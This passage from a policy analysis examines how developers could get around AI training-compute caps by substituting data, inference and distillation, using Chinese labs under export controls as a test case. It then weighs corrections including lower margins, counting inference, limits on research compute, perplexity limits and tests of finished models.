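If a gain shrinks as the developer moves to the new mix, compute is hard to replace and the bias is smaller than the published gains suggest. If the gain grows, the bias is larger. An analyst who has measured the gain at only one mix can't tell which case applies.

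### How much overlap experiments have found

Two studies have measured separate and joint gains, both for changes to a model's design. Gundlach and colleagues found a joint gain of 7.9×, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7×. On a log scale, the joint gain was about two-thirds of the sum of the separate gains.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found much less overlap. They added three improvements to small copies of GPT-2, separately and then together. In a model of about 50 million parameters, the product of the separate gains was 3.65× and the joint gain was 3.48×. At 110 million parameters, the figures were 1.92× and 1.80×. In both cases, the logarithm of the joint gain was at least 90% of the sum of the logarithms of the separate gains.

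Applying these proportions to the 40× above gives between 12× and 35×. The proportions are only a rough guide, because neither study combined data, model size and inference. Architectural improvements may overlap more than those inputs do, since several make training more stable in similar ways.

Two other corrections give totals inside that range. If half of the efficiency trend comes from better data, the total is 23×, or 1.4 OOM. If the developer limits itself to 16 times the inference compute, the total is 20×, or 1.3 OOM. With both corrections, it is about 12×, or 1.1 OOM. A range of 1.0 to 1.4 OOM therefore seems reasonable for science questions with generous inference, and its midpoint of 1.2 OOM, or about 16×, is a fair working figure. That figure could be too high or too low, since no laboratory has trained the combined recipe and compared it with a reference curve.

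### What Chinese developers changed

Chinese laboratories provide the closest thing to a real test, because they have been short of computing power since the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips. The best American laboratories have about 16 times as much, even counting the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

Chinese laboratories responded in part by designing more efficient models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, an essay on Chinese AI, credits them with leading the world in model-efficiency research, citing DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention as an example. According to Sanderson and colleagues, DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips to train a Llama model that performed about as well or worse. That 11-fold difference combines several improvements, including 8-bit arithmetic and a sparse architecture.

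Chinese developers also used other companies' models to make training data. American developers now put more than half of their compute into reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times article *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A laboratory that trains on a strong model's answers can skip much of that computation. In one DeepSeek experiment, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

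Laboratories can also save money by delaying some purchases, and use the savings elsewhere. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, notes that specialised datasets and training problems often sell for far less a few months after their release.

These changes match the predicted shift towards better data and more efficient recipes. Distillation, however, relies on stronger models that someone else has trained, and ByteDance's founder banned distilling models from outside the company. According to one Chinese press account, he argued that copying can close the gap but would make it hard to get ahead.

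### Converting the lag into orders of magnitude

ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that Chinese models trail American ones by 6 to 7 months, and would trail by 13 to 14 months if their developers could not follow American work. The estimate builds on an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP calculated that a 16-fold advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also puts the lag at 6.5 months.

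The 13 months agree with the growth rates used for the index. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so 16× equals a little over 12 months of growth. Closing half of the lead equals a gain of about 4× in effective compute, or 0.6 OOM. Chinese laboratories have therefore made up roughly half of a 1.2 OOM shortfall.

The current lag is uncertain. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that AISI estimated it at four to seven months for the leading open Chinese models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. These estimates are based on release dates, and ChinaTalk adds about two months because American laboratories often keep their best models internal for a while. If the true lag were nine months, Chinese laboratories would have made up only about 0.4 OOM.

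The estimate of 13 to 14 months is much less certain, because nobody has observed Chinese laboratories working without American models to follow. IFP calculated its 13 months from compute alone, so its prediction assumes a fixed recipe and is subject to substitution bias. ChinaTalk attributes the whole difference between prediction and observation to following American work, mostly through distillation. Some of it could equally come from substitution that Chinese laboratories managed by themselves, and the figures can't separate the two.

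The lag is consistent with a working figure of 1.2 OOM. A gain of that size would have closed the whole gap only if American laboratories had gained nothing from the same methods, but they also filter their data, use synthetic text and let models reason at length. The lag measures how much more Chinese laboratories gained from these methods, whereas substitution bias compares a capped developer with an old recipe and so includes the gains that both groups made.

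### Why export controls are an imperfect test of a cap

Export controls differ from a training cap in several ways that affect the comparison:

- They restrict chips for every use. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that they affect the whole AI ecosystem more than any individual training run. A Chinese laboratory therefore has less inference to offer its users, whereas a training cap would free chips for inference. Substitution under a cap could be larger for this reason.
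- Chinese developers have had less money. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, named limited capital alongside export controls as a constraint on Chinese laboratories. Together, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Richer capped developers could spend more on other inputs.
- Developers have found ways round the controls. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports a White House claim that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on banned chips in Thailand. If so, the real shortfall for that run was smaller than the controls imply, and less of K3's performance came from substitution.
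- Chinese laboratories have stronger rivals to learn from. Under a global cap nobody would be training such models, although those already public would remain available for a time.

Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* attributes the small gap to talent, distillation and loopholes in the controls. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants tighter controls, so it has a stake in this explanation, but ChinaTalk's independent account gives similar causes.

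Late 2026 may provide a better test, because Washington has tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad and American developers have made their models harder to distil. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90–99% less data, though it expects them to get round the new defences. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the lag could reach nine months and that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, has allegedly delayed releases for lack of chips. If the lag grew to 13 months while the compute ratio stayed the same, that would suggest Chinese laboratories gain little more from substitution than their rivals do. If it settled well below 13, they would probably have been replacing some compute by their own efforts.

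### Whether capped developers would keep inventing

Chinese laboratories have benefited from methods that richer laboratories discovered first. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how such knowledge spreads when researchers change jobs, gossip, or reconstruct methods from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. If a cap applied to everyone, there would be no uncapped laboratories to learn from, so further progress would depend on how much invention needs large amounts of compute.

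Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated how many operations the original paper's experiments used and how fast the hardware was. About half would still have been possible if the researchers had been limited to the compute used to train the 2019 model GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. The experiments behind the transformer took only 4×10^19 FLOP on a single machine. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations because they compute the same result more efficiently, although testing them can require many chips.

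Barnett counts the compute behind published successes but not failed experiments or later full-scale tests, so the original researchers used more compute than he records. Researchers who were short of compute would also have been more careful with it. For innovations that need more than negligible compute, the requirement is growing about 2.5× a year. If the trend continues, the median such innovation will need about 10^24 FLOP of experiments by 2028.

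His hypothetical limits are also much stricter than the cap in the Scher draft. They restrict a researcher's total operations or total hardware, whereas the Scher draft caps each training run at 10^24 FLOP, hundreds of times the compute used to train GPT-2. On Barnett's evidence, that cap alone would block few inventions.

However, counting innovations gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. Sanderson and colleagues separate compute-independent advances, which help about equally at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. From published results, they estimate gains of 20–50× for the transformer and 7–11× for sparse models, and class both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances they list, such as better normalisation and a new way of encoding word positions, give gains of about 1.7× each.

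Their own experiments support the distinction only partly. Sparse attention, which they class as compute-dependent, improved with scale but never beat the baseline. It needed almost twice the baseline's compute in the smaller model and about the same in the larger one. The joint gain from the compute-independent advances fell from 3.5× to 1.8× as the model doubled in size, which is hard to reconcile with calling them compute-independent. The models tested are also nearly a thousand times smaller than the best model for a run at the cap.

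If invention slowed while the regulator kept applying the old rate, the index would overstate the gains from invention, which could cancel a good part of the 1.2 OOM from substitution. Barnett's results make a large slowdown unlikely at 10^24 FLOP, unless the agreement also restricts research, as the Scher draft does.

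## Correcting the cap

If capped models perform as though they had 16 times their indexed training compute, a regulator could correct for this by dividing the cap by 16. That correction would be too small if the tighter cap led developers to substitute more. A regulator could also count more of the inputs, limit total research compute, or measure the model itself instead of the operations used to produce it.

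### Lowering the cap by a margin

In the budget-100 model, the regulator wants to hold output at 5 and sets the cap at 5 units of compute, because that is what the reference recipe needs. At an elasticity of 1, the developer's output is 21.8, or 4.4 times the target. Dividing the cap by 4.4 gives 1.15. The developer can then spend 98.85 units on other inputs, so its output is √(1.15 × 98.85), or 10.6.

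The correction removes only about half of the error on a log scale, because at an elasticity of 1 output varies with the square root of compute. Cutting compute 4.4-fold therefore cuts output only 2.1-fold. Holding output at 5 requires a cap of 0.25, a twentieth of the original.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output at a cap of 5 | Cap divided by the error | Output at that cap | Cap that holds output at 5 |
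|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 2.63 | 5.1 | 2.57 |
| 1 | 21.8 | 1.15 | 10.6 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 35.9 | 0.70 | 29.2 | none |

At an elasticity of 0.5, simple division almost works, because compute is hard to replace. At an elasticity of 2, no cap works, because a developer with no training compute would still reach an output of 25. No real model can be built without training compute, so the elasticity must fall as training compute approaches zero. But if the inputs are good substitutes over the relevant range, even a large margin achieves little.

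If the gains from other inputs stay at the working figure of 1.2 OOM as the cap falls, the regulator should divide the cap of 10^24 FLOP by 16, to 6×10^22. If capability instead responds to compute as it does in the model at an elasticity of 1, the regulator needs to cut the cap by 2.4 OOM, to 4×10^21. The right cap is probably in between. Strict data filtering helps more in small runs, so that gain should grow as the cap falls, but a model with too little training can't make good use of extra inference.

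A margin is easy to administer at first because it needs no new records. The regulator announces a lower cap, and inspectors count the same operations as before. But enforcement soon gets harder. With a margin of 16 and one year of threefold efficiency gains, the cap would be 2×10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100 chips can perform in about two weeks. The Scher draft lets people keep that many chips outside monitored facilities.

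A tighter cap also gives developers more reason to fight it. At an elasticity of 1, the shadow price of compute in the model is 19 times the market price at a cap of 5, 86 times at 1.15, and about 400 times at 0.25.

The right margin also depends on which capability the regulator is worried about. For recalling facts, the estimated bias was 0.3 to 0.6 OOM, so a margin of 16 would be too strict. For tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as some kinds of hacking, the bias could be 3 OOM, and a margin of 16 would hardly help. Small developers and universities would face the same cap even if they couldn't afford extra data or inference.

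### Counting more of the inputs

A regulator could keep the cap where it is and count more of the compute behind each model. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre calls for standard measurement of all the compute used to train and run AI models, with hard limits on both. If this accounting covered a model's whole training recipe, it would include the compute used to prepare the data and train any teacher model.

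The EU's AI Act already does part of this. Under one of its recitals (explanatory clauses that precede a law's articles), training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data and to fine-tune a model before deployment. So a developer that uses a model to write training text has to count that inference as training compute.

But counting the compute used on data captures very little of the data's value. On the earlier estimates, selecting text for a run at the cap takes about 11% as much compute as the run, and rewriting a third of it takes another 6.5%. If the cap covered these operations, the developer would have to shrink the main run by about 15%, a loss of 0.07 OOM. The better data are worth about 0.3 OOM, so the index would still have quality bias.

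Counting teacher models has a larger effect if the regulator counts all of the teacher's training compute. A student of DeepSeek-V3 would then start at 3×10^24 FLOP, three times the cap, so the rule would in effect ban distillation from the strongest public models. It would do little to stop rewriting, because a model of 1 billion parameters rewrites about as usefully as much larger ones and takes at most 9×10^22 FLOP to train on all the public text of the web. If the regulator instead counted only the operations a teacher used to write the training text, even distillation from strong models would add almost nothing to the student's total.

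A rule on teacher models requires developers to document where their text came from. Compliant developers can document the source of data they generate themselves, but text from the open web already contains a lot of model output, and nobody can tell which model wrote it.

Under the Scher draft's list of approved techniques, the regulator doesn't have to weigh inputs. But the list doesn't limit heavier use of those techniques, and inspectors have to judge every application.

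Inference is a much larger omission. *Beyond Training* compares the EU's threshold, the revoked US order and the emerging British code of practice, and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. It also cites Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to get strong capabilities from a model below a training threshold. Three are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model. The fourth, heavy use of inference, needs no extra training compute.

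Regulators could probably build tools for monitoring inference. *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict it, and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, though they may not be ready for regulators. The ratings hold only if the deployer, the company that runs the model, cooperates. No method is adequate against a powerful state that wants to evade it, but this matters less here because substitution bias concerns developers who obey the law.

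Inference is hard to monitor in practice because it consists of a huge number of short requests, many sent by other programs, whereas a training run is one long job by a customer who is easy to identify. Monitoring requests individually also intrudes on users' privacy. Inspectors under the draft by Scher and colleagues would at least know how much inference was going on, because their first task at each site is to tell whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones.

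With that information, a regulator could add inference to the index at an exchange rate. At Ord's 0.7 OOM of training for each OOM of inference, offering 16 times the base-year inference budget would add 0.84 OOM to a model's effective compute. To offset this, the developer would have to train with about a seventh of the compute. This works only while the developer controls the inference budget. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model for as long as they like, so the regulator would have to assume the largest budget that still improves the model's performance.

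### Limiting all compute for capabilities research

If a single limit covered every counted use of compute, developers could not get around it by moving compute from one use to another. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose such a limit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They would restrict capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute, to delay the point at which AI systems start to speed up AI research dramatically.

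Their definition of capabilities compute includes training stronger models, experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating and filtering data, and any internal inference that supports this work. The company logs every job on its chips, sorts the jobs into capabilities and other uses, and publishes the shares, which an independent auditor checks. In their example, a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on customers changes to 19% on capabilities research and 51% on customers.

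The main advantage of a broader cap against substitution bias is that it puts most of the inputs in the recipe under one limit. A developer that generates more synthetic data then has to give up training or experiments, which brings its behaviour closer to what a fixed-recipe index assumes.

Several inputs remain free:

- Researchers' time and human-written data use almost no compute.
- A cheap technique can still be very useful, such as a small classifier that picks better text. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, treat activities that need little compute as negligible. This is reasonable when adding up compute, but an activity's share of compute says little about how much it improves a model.
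- Customers get more inference. If a company that raised its customers' share from 19% to 51% used all of the increase for longer answers, each question would get 2.7 times the compute, worth about 2× in training compute at Ord's rate.
- The company can buy more chips, since the limit is a share of the total. Going from 64% to 15% is a 4.3-fold cut. If the company's stock of chips grew 2.6-fold a year, as raw computing capacity recently has, it would be back to its original amount of capabilities compute in about a year and a half.

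The proposal does cover a subtler way around the limit, where a company trains on answers it generated for customers. It puts any customer inference later used for training in a separate category, even if the company paraphrases the text first.

The limit also doesn't restrict the size of any one run. A company with a million H100 chips could put its whole 15% into a single run, which at full speed would reach about 10^27 FLOP in a hundred days, a thousand times the cap in the Scher draft. So a regulator would need both the limit and a training cap. Larsen and Dean intend the limit to slow progress. They roughly estimate that starting it in January 2027 would gain a year, but say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

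This is the most expensive correction to administer, because auditors have to account for all of a company's chips and judge the purpose of every large job. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the fuller web version of the proposal, argues that its basic method would not withstand a company trying to mislead the auditors, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. An error of 6 percentage points would be large next to a 15% limit. Westover and Sheffield would rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities research than the reverse, which makes the boundary between them easier to defend but the limit more costly for companies.

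An earlier proposal from the same group reduces the need to judge what compute is used for. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish all the code and results from the safety research, so an auditor would mainly check whether the work was published, not whether it was really about safety.

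Parts of this system would be useful with any of the corrections. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland argues that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research needs verified records of compute, because otherwise a company can do the prohibited work on unmonitored chips.

### Limiting perplexity

The corrections so far all try to predict a model's capability from its inputs. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and agree on common limits based partly on it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it is closer to capability than the inputs are.

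To measure perplexity, a tester gives the model a text it has never seen and records the probability the model assigned to each actual next token. Suppose these probabilities are 0.5, 0.9, 0.25 and 0.8 for four tokens. The average of their negative natural logarithms is 0.60. This is the log-perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss, and is the prediction error that scaling laws describe. Perplexity is e^0.60, or about 1.8, and lower is better. Roughly, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 1.8 equally likely tokens each time.

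OpenAI published log-perplexities for its models, measured on a fixed sample of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI says that strong abilities in hacking and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began to solve long-standing open problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until they can monitor and understand their models better, but did not say what the first limit should be.

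#### What perplexity registers

A perplexity limit captures most of the gains from better pre-training. If better data lets a run of 10^24 FLOP match one of 2×10^24, its loss falls accordingly. Returning to the best split between model size and training length also lowers the loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng et al., 2024) found that models with the same pre-training loss perform the same on various tasks even if they differ in size and amount of training data.

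Better algorithms also lower the loss, so the regulator doesn't need a yearly efficiency multiplier for pre-training. This avoids the disagreement over whether efficiency grows 2.5-fold or 9-fold a year. Because developers track loss throughout a run, the regulator could require them to stop when they reach the limit.

The match with capability is still loose, as the Apple and Yandex experiments showed. Common strings dominate an average over all tokens, so a large improvement in a specialised subject might barely change the average.

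#### What perplexity misses

Pachocki names four weaknesses of perplexity, which Mint's *Explained* sets out in full. Developers use different test sets and different training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It leaves out advances after pre-training, most notably written-out reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Finally, text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Near that minimum, a small fall in perplexity would mean a large gain in ability, so a regulator could easily set a limit slightly too low or too high.

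The third weakness is the serious one for substitution bias. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that in OpenAI's own figures the perplexity score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

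Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* fits a line to 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The line predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. At fixed perplexity, the score rose 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period. A perplexity limit would therefore leave about 52% of the usual rate of progress (interval 35% to 75%).

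Ivanov doubts that the figure of 6.9 points a year would hold under a compute cap, and it could be too low or too high. Developers who couldn't improve pre-training would put more effort into post-training and inference, so progress might be faster. But the models he studied came out while developers were free to scale up reinforcement learning. The Scher draft counts reinforcement learning as training, so a cap that used its definition would slow this kind of progress.

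In the earlier example of a 40× gain on science questions, better data and a larger model together contributed 4×, and extra inference contributed 10×. A perplexity limit set at the reference model's loss would remove the 4× and leave the 10×, which is 1.0 of the 1.6 OOM.

#### Comparing and gaming the score

Perplexity per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 250. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 1.00 and 1.25. A regulator can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text rather than by the number of tokens, and Ivanov made a similar adjustment. The choice of test text may matter less than critics feared. Ord objected that OpenAI tests on code while its recent models train more on code, but Ivanov got nearly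 the same result with web text, code and other material.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) replied to Pachocki on 2 December in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They think an independent body could easily build a shared test set, and they are more worried about gaming. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to every Z in the test, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is. That trick is obvious, and auditors could catch subtler ones by reading the training code or briefly training the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Lawful changes are harder to deal with, because a change such as training a model to predict several tokens at once could make the score hard to interpret even if the developer isn't gaming it. The limit would then have the same defect as the index it was meant to correct, because it would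 depend on developers keeping to an old training method.

Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep finding better algorithms that they couldn't yet use. If someone relaxed the limit, broke it or stole the algorithms, capability would jump. They would therefore limit algorithmic research as well, as the Scher draft does. Most limits have this problem in some form. A limit on research compute, for example, leaves idle capacity that a company could switch back to research.

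They consider it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into an AI system better than any human AI researcher. If they are right, developers could fully obey a perplexity limit and still produce the outcome it was meant to prevent. They still favour the limit as a start that developers could add to.

### Testing finished models

Tests of a finished model can detect gains from every input, including post-training and inference, but they come late. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that developers often learn what a new model can do only after they have built it. By then someone could steal the weights, or the developer could use the model internally. The tests can prevent a model's release but not its creation. They are more useful for correcting the cap on the next models.

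Lifland and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for their limits on compute shares. The government would measure capability with a single composite index and adjust the required shares accordingly. They want the index to include some private benchmarks, so that developers can't train for them. They also want independent evaluators to have access to models that companies use only internally.

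Tests can also show how much substitution a tighter cap causes, which the regulator otherwise has to guess. Suppose models at the cap have four times the effective compute the regulator intended. The regulator cuts the cap fourfold, beyond the usual yearly adjustment for efficiency, and the next models still have twice the intended effective compute. The fourfold cut lowered effective compute only twofold, as it would at an elasticity of 1, so removing the remaining twofold excess would take another fourfold cut.

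This inference depends on the accuracy of the yearly adjustment. If efficiency had improved sixfold rather than threefold, the same test results would appear with no extra substitution. To separate efficiency gains from substitution, the regulator needs someone to train a model each year with the best current algorithms and the old mix of inputs.

Thorough testing takes a lot of compute because some abilities appear only with large inference budgets. Giving a 96-billion-parameter model a thousand tasks with 50 million tokens each takes about 10^22 FLOP, 1% of the compute for a run at the cap. Chips generate text much less efficiently than they train models, so at the rates Sardana and colleagues assume, the tests would take roughly half as much chip time as the training run. A regulator could reserve the largest budgets for the abilities it fears most, and stop increasing a budget when scores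 level off.

Tests still miss abilities that nobody thought to look for. Pachocki stresses that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. A regulator might therefore keep a perplexity limit even with a good testing programme.

### Which corrections to use first

| Correction | What it captures | What it misses | Work for the regulator |
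|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the cap by a margin | The estimated gain from all inputs together | Differences between abilities, and extra substitution under the tighter cap | Little at first, but monitoring must reach small groups of chips |
| Count data preparation and teacher models | Distillation from large models | Most of the value of better data, and inference | Checking where training text came from |
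| Limit capabilities research to a share of compute | Training, experiments, data generation and internal inference | Staff, bought data, customers' inference, and growth in the number of chips | Logging and auditing every chip |
| Limit perplexity | Better data, algorithms and training schedules | Post-training and inference | A shared test set, and auditors who read training code |
| Test finished models | Gains from every input, on the abilities tested | Untested abilities, and any harm before the tests | Large inference budgets and private tests |

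Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with the measures that are easiest to administer and moving to better but more difficult ones. For a regulator that already has a training cap, a sensible order would be:

1. Before the cap takes effect, fix the counting rules. Count every operation that went into a model, including its predecessors, teachers and synthetic data, and define the reference recipe at about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers would already be disclosing their code, data and compute for approval, so this adds little work.
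2. Set a margin for the ability of most concern, using the estimates from existing experiments. A margin of 16 suits science questions, but a regulator worried about hacking needs a much larger one. The margin is a guess, and the regulator should announce that it will change.
3. Test the first capped models with large inference budgets, and use the results to reset the margin every year.
4. Add a perplexity limit once developers and testers have agreed on a common test set. Until then, developers can report perplexity without a limit, which would show how far data and schedules are improving.
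5. Limit the share of compute that goes to capabilities research only if tests show that the other corrections are failing. Verified records of compute should start much earlier, because auditors need time to learn how to check them.

The weak point of this order is its reliance on tests. If capability rose quickly between rounds of testing, the regulator would learn too late that the margin was wrong. A regulator who expected such a rise should put the perplexity limit and the limit on research compute first, despite the extra work.

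### Signs that a correction has failed

Some failures show up in test results and others in how developers spend their money, so a regulator needs both kinds of data:

- Models at the cap keep getting stronger relative to the target after the margin is in place. A one-time excess may mean only that the margin was too small, but an excess that grows every year means that developers are improving an input the index doesn't record.
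- Perplexity stays at the limit while test scores rise. Some rise is normal, and Ivanov's 6.9 points a year is a rough baseline. A faster rise means that developers have shifted their efforts to post-training and inference.
- A model's perplexity is much worse than its test scores would suggest. The developer may have gamed the measure, or may have adopted a training method that the measure doesn't suit.
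- Developers buy much more text from outside suppliers soon after the regulator starts counting the compute for synthetic data. The same generation may have moved to a company whose chips nobody counts.
- The share of compute for capabilities research falls, but the total amount doesn't, because the company has bought more chips.
- The gain from extra inference keeps growing in each year's tests. The margin then needs to grow as well, even if developers have changed nothing about how they train.

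A correction can also go too far. If tests show capped models below the target in every ability that matters, the margin is too large. A margin based on capped developers' behaviour would also overcorrect for developers who stay well below the cap, because the cap no longer binds them and they have no reason to substitute. The regulator should be as ready to raise the cap in these cases as to lower it when the correction is too small, and the rules have to allow for this in advance. Under the Scher draft, either the United States or China could veto an increase.
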